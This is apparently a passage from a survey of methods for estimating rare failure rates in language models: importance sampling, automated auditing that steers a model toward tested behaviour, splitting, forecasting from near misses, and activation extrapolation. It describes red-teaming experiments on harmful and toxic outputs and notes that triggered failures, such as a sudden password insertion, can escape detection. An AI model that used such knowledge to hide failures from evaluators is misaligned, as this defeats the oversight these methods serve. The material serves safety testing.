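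Importance sampling can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose the model in the example also gives a harmful answer in Polish once in 5,000 runs, but the altered model does so only once in a million runs. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the altered model will almost certainly include none of these answers. The estimate stays near 0.00005, although the true failure rate is five times as high, and nothing in the sample indicates a problem. The method is correct on average only because about one in 1,000 such samples contains a harmful Polish answer, which raises the estimate to around 0.2.

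Calculating p(x) and q(x) requires both models' word probabilities, and steering requires access to the model's internals. Outside testers usually have neither for closed models. The experiments covered only single responses from models that don't reason before answering.

Sometimes a tester would rather have an example of a failure than an estimate of its probability. BLOOM-WILT, an automated auditing system, is designed to produce such examples. One language model plays the user in invented scenarios and revises its approach after each scored attempt. To generate the target model's replies, the system combines the target's normal word probabilities with its probabilities when instructed to show the behaviour being tested. It excludes words that the target would almost never choose normally. Developers can study the resulting transcripts or use them in training.

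BLOOM-WILT also measures how likely the unmodified model is to produce the words in each reply, but this isn't a failure rate. The system can miss failures in scenarios that the auditing model never generates. It may also find nothing if the target refuses to show the behaviour even when instructed to, because the combined probabilities then hardly favour the behaviour.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If every response that reaches level k must first have reached level k − 1, the probability of reaching the last level K is

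P(level K) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level K | level K − 1).

Five steps with a probability of 10% each multiply to a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. A tester can estimate each step's probability from a few hundred runs, while direct sampling takes 100,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long response. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, which all had at least 878 tokens (words or parts of words). They then made small changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that took the response below that length. The longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth after another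 round had at least 8,118. In the final round, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so they estimated that a random prompt would produce a response that long about 0.03% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335).

The search took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one response of that length. The method needs only the model's responses, so it also works on closed models. In four checks on open models, its average estimates agreed with direct sampling.

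But these figures don't predict how often users will see such responses. Each prompt is 40 tokens chosen by a random procedure that uses a small language model's representation of words. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Sonnet's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

Splitting can also estimate the failure rate of a single prompt, with partly written responses as the levels. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation to do this. The model writes many responses in parallel, and at regular checkpoints the method sorts them into groups. It copies responses in groups with few responses and removes some from groups with many, keeping the total weight of each group the same.

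Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look suspicious. Each response has a weight of 0.001, so the suspicious group has a total weight of 0.01 and the rest have 0.99. The method then generates 500 continuations from each group. Each continuation from the suspicious group has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, so if 50 of them end in a failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%. All the text still comes from the original model. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it very noisy.

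To test the method, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model continues a harmless opening with toxic text. About a million direct runs gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each test of the other methods used 14,336 responses. The table gives all rates per 100,000 responses, and its direct-sampling row is calculated from the reference rate.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between tests | Tests with an estimate of zero |
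|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Splitting, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Splitting, groups by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Splitting, groups by activations, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

Only the last version had a smaller standard deviation than direct sampling, about what direct sampling would achieve with twice as many runs. That gain is much smaller than the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues report in their own tests. However, this version nearly always gave a positive estimate, while direct sampling would usually return zero. The average estimates are too uncertain to rank the methods by accuracy, because the reference rate comes from only 13 toxic stories.

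The groups worked best when they were based on the model's activations early in the story and on the story's toxicity later. A story's first few words are rarely toxic, so a toxicity score can't separate the dangerous beginnings from the harmless ones. The ideal score would be the probability that the unfinished response ends in a failure. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, before the first word this probability is the failure rate, so computing the ideal score would already give the rate we are trying to estimate.

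Splitting can fail if the responses that will fail are indistinguishable from the others until the failure occurs. For example, a model that suddenly inserts a password into an ordinary answer may give no earlier sign of it. Every group then has the same chance of failing, so splitting has no advantage over direct sampling.

Weighted ensemble sampling has an advantage if the tester later changes the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the same stories. The best versions of their method stayed within about 3% of the reference rate, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low at the lowest threshold, because its altered model had produced mostly extremely toxic stories and too few milder ones.

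### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can also use the failure rates of individual prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest failure rates often follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the failure rate that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c),

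where C and c are positive constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest failure rates in a test.

For example, suppose one prompt in ten has a failure rate above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. Going from one in ten to one in 1,000, a hundredfold change, halves the exponent from −8 to −4. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will have a failure rate above 10⁻², or 1%.

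The main experiment covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts that asked for the instructions in different ways. The researchers measured how likely the tested model was to reply with one harmful sentence, because they could calculate this from its word probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

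The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated failure rates from at least 100 sampled responses per prompt, counting a response as a failure if it contained a key word from the instructions. In three out of four cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's failure rate would exceed 50%.

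Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rates for such forecasts with importance sampling, which takes less compute than direct sampling. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they seem to have divided the rewordings at random, which would put versions of nearly every original request in both sets. A forecast for entirely new requests would probably be less accurate.

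A forecast is impossible if every prompt passes all 100 of its runs, because every estimated failure rate is then zero and there is no line to fit. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as those in the test. It will miss a failure with a narrow trigger if no prompt in the sample comes close to setting it off. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the sample, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

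### When the estimate is zero

An estimate of zero from importance sampling or splitting is another null result, and it may only mean that the method failed to reach the rare outputs. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so any method that relies on finding one will return zero. But we can easily estimate the probability of that code as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

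ARC therefore also studied activation extrapolation, which doesn't require examples of the failure. The best version records a model's activations on many random inputs and splits each set into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that n inputs give n² artificial sets, and counts how many would produce the failure. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

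Tests on tiny language models compared methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, but many of its estimates were zero. ARC's error measure would have given a zero estimate an infinite error, so the researchers adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester doesn't know the true probabilities, so they can't make this adjustment.

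*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats the comparison with a measure that gives zero estimates a large but finite penalty. Users can also choose how much more heavily the measure penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With one common setting, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

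The best method depended on how heavily underestimates counted relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, a new method that applies splitting to the model's activations beat activation extrapolation on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation won because its estimates tend to be too high. The new method can fail too, because it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the activations, and on some inputs this led to severe underestimates.

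A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. The less biased method is more useful to a developer with limited time to fix many possible failures, because inflated estimates could lead them to work on the wrong problems.
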